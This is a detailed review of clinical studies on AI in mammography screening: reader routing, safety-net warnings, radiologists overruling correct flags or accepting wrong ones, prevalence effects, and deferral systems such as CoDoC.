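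Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", or 82 compared with 93. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, calls the reduction nonsignificant. The researchers chose the trial's size to test the 20% margin. By the usual formula, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

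The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues report these counts only as description. The counts are encouraging, because a harmful loss of second readings would be expected to raise them, but they are subsets of the same interval cancers, whose total differed by only 11 between the groups.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338/(338 + 82) for the AI group. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the group without AI did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

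The two groups were nearly equal in size, but doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers similar, so the AI method probably found many that would otherwise have been found at a later screening round, or never. Earlier diagnosis may help women whose cancers would have grown, but detecting a cancer that would never have caused harm is overdiagnosis. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, with no increase in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ. This makes widespread overdiagnosis less likely, but only the next screening rounds will show how many later cancers the method prevents.

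The trial gives good evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two without it for most exams, at least among the mostly experienced radiologists of a single Swedish reading unit. It cannot separate the effect of routing from the effect of the scores and marks, because the AI group got all three. It also does not test leaving an AI result unreviewed, since at least one radiologist read every exam.

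### PRAIM: a tag for normal exams and a late warning

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied AI in routine German screening in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software came from Vara, which employed some of the researchers and also supplied the system in the German simulation of decision referral. Radiologists in PRAIM still read every exam, unlike in that simulation.

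The software uses two models. One is tuned to miss as few cancers as possible. It labels about 60% of exams as normal, and radiologists see this label in their worklist before they open the images. The other model is tuned to avoid false alarms and selects the most suspicious 1.5% of exams for what the researchers call a safety net. The remaining exams have no label.

The safety net stays hidden during the radiologist's first reading, so she cannot rely on it to form her initial judgment. If she calls one of the selected exams unsuspicious, an alert shows her where the AI found something, and she must accept or reject the suggestion. She sees the alert only when she and the AI disagree.

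At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 women. The safety net selected 3,959 of their exams and showed a warning in 2,233. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these warnings, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. This is one cancer for every 11 warnings shown, and 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Of the women recalled after a warning, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in that group.

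These figures are strong evidence that a late warning can lead a radiologist to correct her own mistake. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but this is true only if the second radiologist had also judged the exam normal. The 1,156 rejected warnings are harder to judge because some rejections spared a healthy woman a recall, while others may have left a cancer undetected. The researchers plan to check this after two to three years of follow-up. An NHS study of arbitration examines the same kind of decision.

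Exams tagged as normal show how well reviewers catch cancers that the AI confidently missed. The AI group had 154,891 of these exams. Radiologists took 8,032 of them to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and the discovery of 20 cancers. Without human review of the exams tagged as normal, screening would have missed those 20 cancers and avoided 1,885 false positives. The researchers calculated that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15% lower.

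That calculation can count only the cancers that radiologists found in tagged exams. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged exam, compared with 30 seconds on one without a label. In the control group, where neither radiologist submitted a report through the AI software, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 exams that the AI had rated normal. That is 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. Chance or differences between the exams may explain the gap, but the tag could also have made radiologists less watchful. If so, the AI missed more cancers than the 20 counted.

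### Why PRAIM cannot settle the size of the benefit

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI. The increase in ductal carcinoma in situ, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, made up more than half of the difference in detection. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater worry here than in MASAI. The study has not yet reported interval cancers.

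PRAIM was observational, and radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI software. Because the normal tag was visible in the worklist, some of them read the exams tagged normal with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest. The usual program had tools that helped with suspicious images, such as one that enlarged all four views at once. As a result, the control group contained more of the exams likely to show cancer. The researchers had not foreseen this and had to change their analysis plan.

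For each exam, the researchers estimated how likely it was to be read with the AI software, given who the readers were and whether the AI had rated it normal. They then gave the most weight to exams that were about equally likely to be read with or without the software, so that they compared similar exams in both groups. Without this weighting, detection was only about 8% higher in the AI group, so more than half of the reported 17.6% increase depends on the weighting.

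The adjustment may still be right. The unweighted comparison puts the AI group at a disadvantage, and the result barely changed when the researchers also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round. In a check that should have shown no effect of AI, the method gave an average difference of 0.8%. But weighting can balance the groups only on recorded factors. If a radiologist switched programs because an image looked difficult at a glance, the AI's tag would only partly capture the reason for that choice. MASAI assigned exams at random, so such choices could not affect which group a woman was in.

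### The Dutch study: review only when the AI is unsure

Verboom and colleagues' 2025 Dutch study is the only one of the three in which the AI would decide some exams without a radiologist. According to the RSNA release, the data covered 41,469 exams of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, including 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. The researchers split the women into two equal groups, using the first to set the limits for risk and uncertainty and the second to test them. The AI came from ScreenPoint Medical, which also makes the software used in MASAI, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*.

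Their measure of uncertainty was entropy. For a result with two possible values, such as cancer or no cancer, and a probability *p* of cancer, it is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

At a probability of 50%, each of the two terms contributes 0.5, so *H* is 1 bit, the maximum. At 2%, the first term is 0.11 and the second is 0.03, so *H* is about 0.14 bits. *H* is the same at 98%, because the prediction is equally uncertain whether cancer is very likely or very unlikely. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* applies the same formula to recall decisions in liver cancer screening.

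A limit on entropy is the same as a lower and an upper limit on the probability. For instance, if radiologists read every exam with entropy above 0.5 bits, they read those with probabilities between 11% and 89%, and the AI decides the rest. Entropy calculated from one average probability therefore adds no information to that probability.

The Dutch method calculates uncertainty as the entropy of the most suspicious region, but bases recall on the malignancy score of the whole exam. An exam with a malignancy score of 30 could therefore have an uncertainty of 0.57, although the entropy of a 30% probability is 0.88.

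The regional scores are also unlikely to be calibrated probabilities. An exam with an uncertainty of 0.57 still counted as certain, and that value, in bits, corresponds to a probability of about 13%. Yet most exams exceeded the limit, although fewer than 1% involved a cancer. The entropy therefore measures how close an exam is to the middle of the model's own scale. It can still rank exams usefully, and the limit was set using data with known outcomes, but a hospital should not read the entropy as the true uncertainty about a patient.

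Under the uncertainty limit, two radiologists read 61.9% of exams and the AI alone read the rest. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 for standard double reading, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7.

The uncertainty signal separated exams that were easier for the AI from harder ones. Among exams with a certain result, the AI scored a random exam with cancer higher than a random exam without cancer 96% of the time, compared with 87% among exams with an uncertain result. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result. Even among the certain exams, the AI's sensitivity was slightly lower than that of two radiologists, at 85.4% compared with 88.9%.

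Besides the exam of the 67-year-old woman with an uncertainty of 0.86, the routing would have sent radiologists the exam of a 63-year-old woman with an invasive cancer. The AI gave her exam a malignancy score of 44, which was too low for a recall, but an uncertainty of 0.98. Both radiologists had found the exam suspicious in the original screening.

The release describes only one cancer found at screening that the hybrid method would have missed, the ductal carcinoma in situ in the 52-year-old woman with a score of 30. It appeared as calcifications, small deposits of calcium in the breast. Like the AI, the first radiologist missed the cancer and rated the breast as normal, but the second rated it as suspicious. Double reading caught the cancer because of that second reading, but the hybrid method removes both readings when the AI is certain.

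A single missed cancer is a good result, but past exams can only partly test the method. The radiologists' decisions came from the records, so the study assumes that they would read just as well if they saw only uncertain exams. If the AI would have recalled a woman whom the radiologists sent home, nobody had examined her further at the time, so the records would show a cancer only if it was found later. The test half contained only about 17 interval cancers, far too few to show whether the method would change how many occur.

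Verboom told AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal, that the figures would not carry over exactly to other countries. In the United States, for example, only one radiologist usually reads each exam, so AI has no second reading to eliminate. She considers a prospective trial the best next step.

The AI alone would have made 19% of the recalls. Verboom thinks it may be more acceptable for radiologists to review those too. In the study's conclusion, as AJMC quotes it, the researchers suggest that AI alone should read only exams with a low probability of cancer and high certainty. With that change, a radiologist would review every exam before a woman was recalled, but cancers that the AI confidently passed would still be missed.

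Having no radiologist read some exams does not necessarily save more work than having at least one read every exam. Excluding consensus meetings and arbitration, the Dutch rule needs about 124 radiologist readings per 100 women because two radiologists read every uncertain exam, while MASAI needed about 108 with at least one radiologist reading every exam.

### Which study tests review of uncertain output

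The three methods would treat the same mammogram differently:

| What the AI finds | MASAI | PRAIM | Dutch hybrid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly normal | One radiologist, who sees a low score | Two radiologists, who may see a "normal" tag | No radiologist; the AI clears the woman |
| Unclear | One radiologist, or two at a score of 10 | Two radiologists, without a label | Two radiologists |
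| Almost certainly cancer | Two radiologists, who can see marks | Two radiologists, with a warning if one calls it normal | No radiologist; the AI recalls the woman |

Only the Dutch study tests review of uncertain output, and it uses past exams. MASAI assigns readers by risk. Its score-10 group, which got two readers, must have included many exams that were uncertain in the ordinary sense, since only one in 14 led to a cancer diagnosis, but it also included the exams most likely to show cancer. PRAIM comes closer because its software labels an exam only when it is confident. But those labels did not decide who read an exam, and the safety net prompts radiologists to reconsider an output the AI is confident in. Neither MASAI nor PRAIM can therefore show that it is safe to leave an AI's confident results unread.

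## Radiologists who overrule correct AI and accept wrong AI

Radiologists who review AI output in breast screening sometimes reject correct findings and accept wrong ones. Some experiments have found both errors.

### AI as the second reader in the NHS

The British screening programme also uses double reading. At some centres a panel arbitrates only when the two readers disagree, and at others it reviews every exam that either reader wants to recall. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested how panels decide when Google's mammography AI replaces the second reader. They took past exams of 50,000 women from two London centres, each using a different arbitration rule, and could use 45,602 of them. Most of the others had implants or a non-standard number of images, which the AI cannot process.

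Both arms of the study included the same women. The human arm used the recorded decisions of the two original readers, while the AI arm combined the first reader's decision with the AI's. When the centre's rule called for arbitration, two readers from a group of 22 made a new decision together. The group arbitrated 8,732 cases.

Each pair first looked at the current mammogram and the previous one, if there was one. They then saw the first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or the AI's boxes around suspicious areas. The software scored each box but did not display the score, so the pair could not tell a box that had barely passed the threshold from one that had scored very high. Only one of the 22 had used AI before.

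To test whether the AI arm would have found cancers earlier, the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, which includes the next screening round three years later. This long follow-up is also why sensitivity was only about 50% in both arms, since half of the cancers came to light after the original screening. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

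| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Human arm: flagged by either reader | Human arm: recalled after arbitration | AI arm: flagged by reader or AI | AI arm: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between rounds | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next round | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

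Before arbitration, the AI arm had detected 70 more cancers than the human arm. Afterwards the lead was 9, a difference that chance could explain. Sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.7 percentage points worse to 3.2 better. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 5 points, so the AI arm was clearly non-inferior. Specificity was also non-inferior, at 96.8% compared with 96.5%.

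The companion study shows how much a simulation can miss if it stops before arbitration. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the same AI on exams of 115,973 women from five NHS services. The AI flagged 54.1% of the cancers, against 43.7% for the first reader, with slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). It also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. They calculated that replacing the second reader with the AI would raise the detection rate before arbitration by 17.7%. When real panels arbitrated in the study by Warren and colleagues, the rate rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000.

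The AI arm needed 46% fewer screen readings, even with two people reading the exams the AI could not process. But the number of arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283, and more than doubled at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimated a 40% saving in reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. But under that assumption, their own counts give a saving of about a third, close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues calculated for the five services.

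### Was it reasonable to overrule the AI?

The arbitration panels correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 (74%) of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged. They also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer. Of these cancers, 13 were found at the original screening, 28 between rounds and 52 at the next round. In Google's own account of the research, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) call these 93 decisions mistakes and recommend work on trust and on explaining the AI's results.

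Many of the 93 decisions look defensible given what the panels could see. Expert readers had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of the women. In 36 of these, the AI's boxes were all in the wrong place. The AI was right that these women had cancer, but a recall would have directed doctors to the wrong spot. In another 20, it boxed the cancer but also other areas. In 4 women with more than one cancer, it found one and missed another. In the remaining 24, it boxed only the cancer.

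Even when a box is in the right place, the cancer may not have been visible. For cancers found later, the experts used the diagnostic images, where available, to mark the old mammogram. The panel did not have these images, and the figures from Lång and colleagues imply that most interval cancers show no highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram, even in retrospect. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025), 14 radiologists assessed 26 cancers that either the AI or the human readers had missed, and often described them as poorly visible.

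The panels also had evidence that the AI did not use. Three-quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram for comparison, versus half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. An area that has looked the same for three years is less worrying than a new one. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers said the AI was unreliable on exams with earlier images.

If the panels had accepted every recall they rejected, they would have found the 93 cancers but added 2,307 false positives, or one cancer for every 26 additional recalls. Of the recalls actually made in the AI arm, one in five found a cancer. The recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%. Few screening programmes would accept that, so overruling the AI was reasonable as a general policy.

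The panels were much less successful at telling good AI flags from bad ones. The AI had flagged roughly 105 of the cancers that doctors found only later, and the panels overruled it on 80 of them, or about 76%, almost the same as the 74% for women without cancer. For cancers found at the original screening, they overruled it on only 13 of about 330. The panels recognised cancers already visible to screening readers, but when the AI flagged an earlier and fainter one, they rejected it about as often as they rejected a false alarm. The hidden box scores might have helped them choose, though the study did not test this.

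Faint images are probably only part of the explanation. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 54,991 women, compared panel decisions on exams that only the AI had flagged with those on exams that only one radiologist had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that panels recalled 4.6% of the AI-only group and 14.2% of the radiologist-only group. Yet 22% of the women recalled from the AI-only group had cancer, compared with 3.4% from the other. Per 1,000 flags, these recalls found about 10 cancers for the AI and 5 for the radiologist. The panels seem to have required stronger evidence to act on an AI flag than on a radiologist's. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a smaller gap for invasive cancer alone, 13% compared with about 3%. Only follow-up for interval cancers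 can show how many women with cancer the panels did not recall.

The French experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, in which four radiologists reviewed a first reader's marks, supports this. The second readers dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers, all marked by the AI. They were also better at correcting the AI's errors than a radiologist's, and their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high for the AI's readings as for equally accurate readings by a radiologist. But distrust of AI cannot fully explain the 13 dismissals, because in 6 of them the second reader did not know whether the marks came from an AI or a colleague, and the marks looked the same either way. The cancers were mostly small or subtle, and the AI's many false marks may have made its correct ones less convincing.

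### Accepting a wrong suggestion

The best-known experiment on the opposite failure, accepting wrong AI, comes from Cologne. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

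Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. More experienced radiologists were misled less often, especially by suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

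These figures overstate what a hospital should expect. The researchers invented the suggestions, with an error rate of 12 in 40, far higher than that of a system in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the answers, and a wrong BI-RADS category does not always change whether a woman is recalled. The gap between results with correct and wrong suggestions also combines the help from the correct ones with the harm from the wrong ones. The experiment is convincing evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at all levels of experience, but not of how often this happens in practice.

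Receiving advice may affect physicians more than who it comes from. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, which they believed came from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller study from July 2026 that does include unaided reading. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers assess 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these exams. On healthy exams where the AI had marked something, however, the readers' specificity rose from 21% alone to 39% with the AI.

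The readers could therefore dismiss many false marks, yet they missed more cancers when there was no mark. A mark gives the reader a specific place to check, which an unmarked exam does not. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test set contained far more AI errors than real screening would and the study had only 10 readers.

Less experienced readers also have trouble with false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists on 20 brain scans, half of which contained at least one false AI finding. The group included three residents with no more than a year of neuroradiology, three board-certified radiologists and three experienced neuroradiologists. Each radiologist read every scan with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. When using the AI, they looked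 at its marks before the original images.

Without the AI, the residents confidently rated the falsely marked vessels as normal in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in only 7, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The experienced neuroradiologists rated 19 of 30 as normal with and without the AI. The AI also raised the residents' sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Because every scan contained at least one AI finding, the study could not test how readers respond when the AI marks nothing. Many readers were not much concerned about aneurysms the AI might overlook and assumed that its makers had tuned it to miss very little, an attitude that would make such misses dangerous.

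Two of the radiologists gave a legal reason for following up an AI finding even when they doubted it. If the patient later had a ruptured aneurysm, the AI's mark would be on record. A reviewer in that position has a personal reason not to overrule the AI, even with the authority to do so.

### Rare cancers and lists sorted by AI

Radiologists also change their decisions according to how much cancer they expect to see. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave three radiologists the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists did not know the proportion. They read in the usual way, with two readers and a consensus discussion, and found 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% for the radiologists who had read the same mammograms in ordinary screening. Specificity fell from 98% in screening to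 67% in the test.

The researchers think the test readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall patients. Other differences may have contributed. The test readers were different radiologists, they had no earlier images, and a false positive in a test harms nobody.

A shift of this kind is a sensible response to the odds. Suppose a radiologist recalls a woman when she thinks the chance of cancer is at least 2%. That chance depends partly on the image and partly on how common cancer is among the exams she reads:

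odds after seeing the image = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often an image like this one occurs in women with cancer than in healthy women. The next table gives the ratio the radiologist would need before recalling a woman from each of four lists. For the sorted lists, it uses the cancers found at each score in the interim MASAI data.

| List of exams | Share with cancer | Likelihood ratio needed for a recall |
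|---|---|---|
| Test set, half with cancer | 50% | 0.02 |
| MASAI, risk score 10 | 7.2% | 0.26 |
| Unsorted screening | 0.8% | 2.5 |
| MASAI, risk scores 1–7 | 0.02% | About 100 |

In unsorted screening, the radiologist would recall a woman whose image is 2.5 times more typical of cancer than of health. On the low-risk list, she would need an image 100 times more typical of cancer, because nearly all the women she recalled on weaker signs would be healthy. A cancer that the AI has wrongly given a low score must therefore look far more obvious before she acts on it, so she becomes less likely to catch the model's errors where the model is most confident.

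She may also look less carefully. The readers in the NHS study assessed an average of 6,000 exams a year. At that rate, a reader would find about one cancer a year on a list like the last one in the table. The short reading times for exams tagged as normal in PRAIM may be a sign of less careful reading, or just a sensible saving of time.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect lower sensitivity on low-risk lists, but they tested only lists with an extremely high proportion of cancer. MASAI's interval-cancer result suggests that any such loss did not outweigh the overall benefits of its AI method. A hospital could measure the effect directly by adding old exams with known cancers to the low-risk list and counting how many of those cancers the readers find.

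When a system sends radiologists only the uncertain exams, the effect depends on how many it sends. The Dutch hybrid method would send them 62% of exams. Even if these included every cancer, the share with cancer would rise only from 0.9% to 1.4%, so the radiologists would probably behave much as before. If a system sent only the most doubtful 5% of exams, and these included 70% of the cancers, one in eight of the women whose exams they read would have cancer. The radiologists would probably catch more of the model's misses among these exams but also recall more healthy women, which would raise both *d* and *h* in the formula for remaining error. Results from ordinary screening would not accurately predict either value.

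The AI's threshold can influence readers in the same way. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues repeated their test with AI results on screen, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Both moved towards the AI's figures, 69% and 96%. The readers found 16 cancers they had missed without the AI, but missed 39 they had found without it. They were more likely to drop a correct suspicion when the signs were subtle, such as distorted tissue, than when they saw calcifications.

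### Countermeasures and their results

The obvious way to guard against a misleading suggestion is to form an opinion before seeing it. PRAIM's late warnings work this way, and they led radiologists to correct some of their own misses. The NHS panels also looked at the images before they saw the AI's boxes, which may have protected them from false alarms but did not help them recognise the correct flags. In the aneurysm study, the residents saw the marks first and followed many false ones. None of these studies compared the two orders on the same task, so they cannot show how much the order matters.

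A radiologist who reads the images before seeing the AI's output may still dismiss a faint asymmetry she noticed if the AI marks nothing. If she has to record her first opinion and any later change, the hospital can at least count how often this happens and how often the first opinion was right.

Sossavi and colleagues used random assignment to test the effect of telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist. When the AI had read first, second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings if they knew this and in 13.6% if they did not. They dismissed about the same number of correct AI marks, 7 with the information and 6 without. This result is a good reason to tell reviewers where a mark comes from, which is simple and free. However, the experiment was small and its sample was enriched with cancers.

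Showing the AI's confidence is a common proposal. Warren and colleagues recommend it for each box, and RSNA reports that Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The radiologists in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had a score from 0 to 100 for each exam and each marked finding, yet they still missed 39 cancers they had previously found, though they might have missed more without the scores. Evidence on training is no stronger, because the trial that Sánchez reviews tested language-model advice and had no untrained group.

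Developers can also change how often the AI flags an exam. Chen's team recommends settings that reduce missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. But in the NHS results, the cancers on which panels overruled the AI had an average of 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 for all cancers. Warren and colleagues suspect that the extra boxes distracted the panels from the correct one. In the eye-tracking study, the median reading time also rose, from 25 seconds without marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

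A threshold that works on old data may also fail on new exams. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI on 9,266 current exams at 12 London sites without affecting patients' care. With an initial threshold based on 2016 data, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. In clinical use, most of the additional flags would have gone to arbitration panels, with even fewer cancers among them.

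## Systems built to defer or abstain in screening and sepsis care

Routing cases to a clinician based only on the model's uncertainty does not account for how well the clinician does on those cases. Some systems therefore fit the routing rule to past data on both the model and the clinician, an approach known as learning to defer.

### CoDoC: finding the scores at which clinicians do better

The best-known medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which researchers at Google developed. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it in a preprint, and the final version appeared in Nature Medicine in 2023. CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic model without changing it. For each past case, it needs the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's decision, and the true outcome,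 for instance from a biopsy, but not the image. It uses these records to find the scores at which clinicians decided better than the model, and it defers new cases with those scores to a clinician.

In an invented example of the calculation, 100 women have cancer and 9,900 do not. The AI recalls every woman with a score of 0.5 or more.

| AI score | Women with cancer | Found by AI | Found by clinician | Women without cancer | Recalled by AI | Recalled by clinician | Advantage of deferring |
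|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 7,700 | 0 | 200 | −0.5 |
| 0.2–0.5 | 15 | 0 | 8 | 1,450 | 0 | 60 | +3.7 |
| 0.5–0.8 | 25 | 25 | 22 | 700 | 700 | 100 | +1.5 |
| 0.8–1 | 55 | 55 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 | −2.3 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 81 | 9,900 | 750 | 380 | |

The last column weighs the two kinds of error against each other:

advantage = λ · (change in sensitivity) + (1 − λ) · (change in specificity)

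Changes are in percentage points, and λ is the programme's weight on sensitivity, here 0.5. In the band from 0.2 to 0.5, the clinician finds 8 more cancers than the AI, which raises sensitivity by 8 points, and recalls 60 more healthy women, which lowers specificity by 0.6 points. The advantage is therefore 0.5 × (8 − 0.6), or 3.7. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive, so the clinician decides the two middle bands and the AI decides the rest. Together they find 85 cancers with 210 false positives, which is better than either alone, and the clinician reads only 22% of the exams.

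The rule allows some confident errors. In the lowest band, the AI clears all five women who have cancer. The clinician would have found one of them but would also have produced 200 false positives, so the rule leaves the decision to the AI. Which bands are deferred also depends on λ. In the band from 0.5 to 0.8, deferring misses 3 more cancers but avoids 600 false positives. A programme that considers one missed cancer worse than 200 false positives would let the AI decide in that band.

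CoDoC makes the same calculation with smooth curves instead of bands. In their German simulation, Leibig and colleagues searched for the score limits that gave the best result on past data. When those data contain few cancers, many pairs of limits do equally well and the choice between them is arbitrary, whereas smoothing gives a single answer. Dvijotham and colleagues found almost no difference between the methods on large datasets, but CoDoC did better when fewer than 1,000 cases were available to fit the rule.

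### What CoDoC achieved on stored decisions

The main test of CoDoC used records of 25,856 women from two English screening centres, 414 of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within 39 months. When CoDoC deferred an exam, the researchers used the decision two readers had made at the time, with arbitration if needed. They report 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same false-negative rate, and 66% less reading for clinicians.

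In the preprint's table, CoDoC has a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 96.9%, compared with 67.6% and 96.1% for double reading. This means false positives fall by about a fifth, so the 25% figure may come from a slightly different setting. Either reduction would be a useful improvement.

Other settings show a clearer tradeoff between sensitivity and specificity. In one, sensitivity rose to 71.0% but specificity fell to 95.1%, which the researchers counted as non-inferior because their margin was 5 percentage points. Among these women, this setting would find about 14 more cancers and produce about 250 more false positives. In another, CoDoC deferred to a single reader and needed only 15% of one reader's workload. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this version as more accurate than double reading, but its sensitivity was 64.4%, which means about 13 fewer cancers found, and its specificity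 was only 0.4 points higher.

CoDoC can compensate for some of a model's weaknesses without being given information about them. The AI had lower specificity than the readers for women over 70, and CoDoC deferred more of these women's exams, although it had no information about age. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but the readers alone still did better in that group.

The approach also worked with another developer's AI on exams from New York. CoDoC matched the single reader's sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with about half the reading. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered CoDoC's sensitivity by 3 points. The researchers also tried the AI from the main test, which was trained on British and American exams, on women from an American community screening centre that had supplied none of the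 training data. The AI was less accurate there, but after the researchers refitted the deferral rule with local cases, the combination of AI and reader again did better than either alone.

In tuberculosis screening, deferring some cases to radiologists improved the results of three out of five commercial AI systems, but brought no significant improvement for the two most accurate. The data came from 23,954 people who had a chest X-ray and a molecular sputum test at three screening centres in Dhaka. Many programmes use the X-ray to decide who gets the more expensive sputum test. The researchers combined CoDoC with each AI system and radiologists' readings. For the three systems that improved, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% compared with the AI alone, and a radiologist had to read about one X-ray in three or four.

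The researchers then checked whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two. They allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted the rule directly to the test answers, which gives an upper limit for any rule based on the score. Even this rule was barely better than the AI alone. The AI was so much more accurate than the radiologists that its score could not identify a group of cases worth sending to them. Hospitals could run the same check on their own records before paying for review, and again after upgrading a model, since a better model may leave less for the reviewer to correct.

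All these results come from simulations. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), Google DeepMind's own account, describes the research as "purely theoretical". No clinician received a case because CoDoC had deferred it. The NHS arbitration study gives reason for caution, because most of the AI's additional detections were lost once real panels had to decide on them.

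### Learned deferral compared with plain uncertainty

CoDoC does not change the diagnostic model, but other methods add "defer" to the network's possible outputs. Wundram and Baumgartner suspected that such a network would learn patterns specific to its training images and perform poorly on unfamiliar ones, so they compared two such methods with five plain uncertainty measures in a glaucoma experiment.

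One of the learned methods trains the network to minimise

*L* = −log *p*(correct answer) − β · log *p*(defer)

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to each answer. The first term penalises a low probability for the correct diagnosis, and the second a low probability for deferring. A larger β therefore leads to more deferral. With unlimited data and perfect training, this network would defer whenever the true probability of the likelier diagnosis was below β. At β = 0.9, it would defer every image on which it could not be at least 90% sure. In theory, then, this method does the same as a limit on a well-calibrated confidence score.

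In practice, the limit on a score is easier to adjust because a hospital can change it at any time, whereas changing β requires retraining the network. Wundram and Baumgartner trained ten versions of each learned method, and small changes in the cost setting greatly altered how many images a version deferred. Deferral improved accuracy on the remaining images only up to a deferral rate of about 15% for one method and 40% for the other. On blurred or noisy images, lowering the cost of deferral sometimes made a network defer less, when it should have deferred more.

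SWAG gave the best results. It records how a network's internal weights vary during training, draws ten slightly different networks from that range, and measures how far their predictions differ. Only SWAG and a Bayesian neural network still worked on noisy images. The Bayesian network would be hard to use because its uncertainty values were so small that the limits differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

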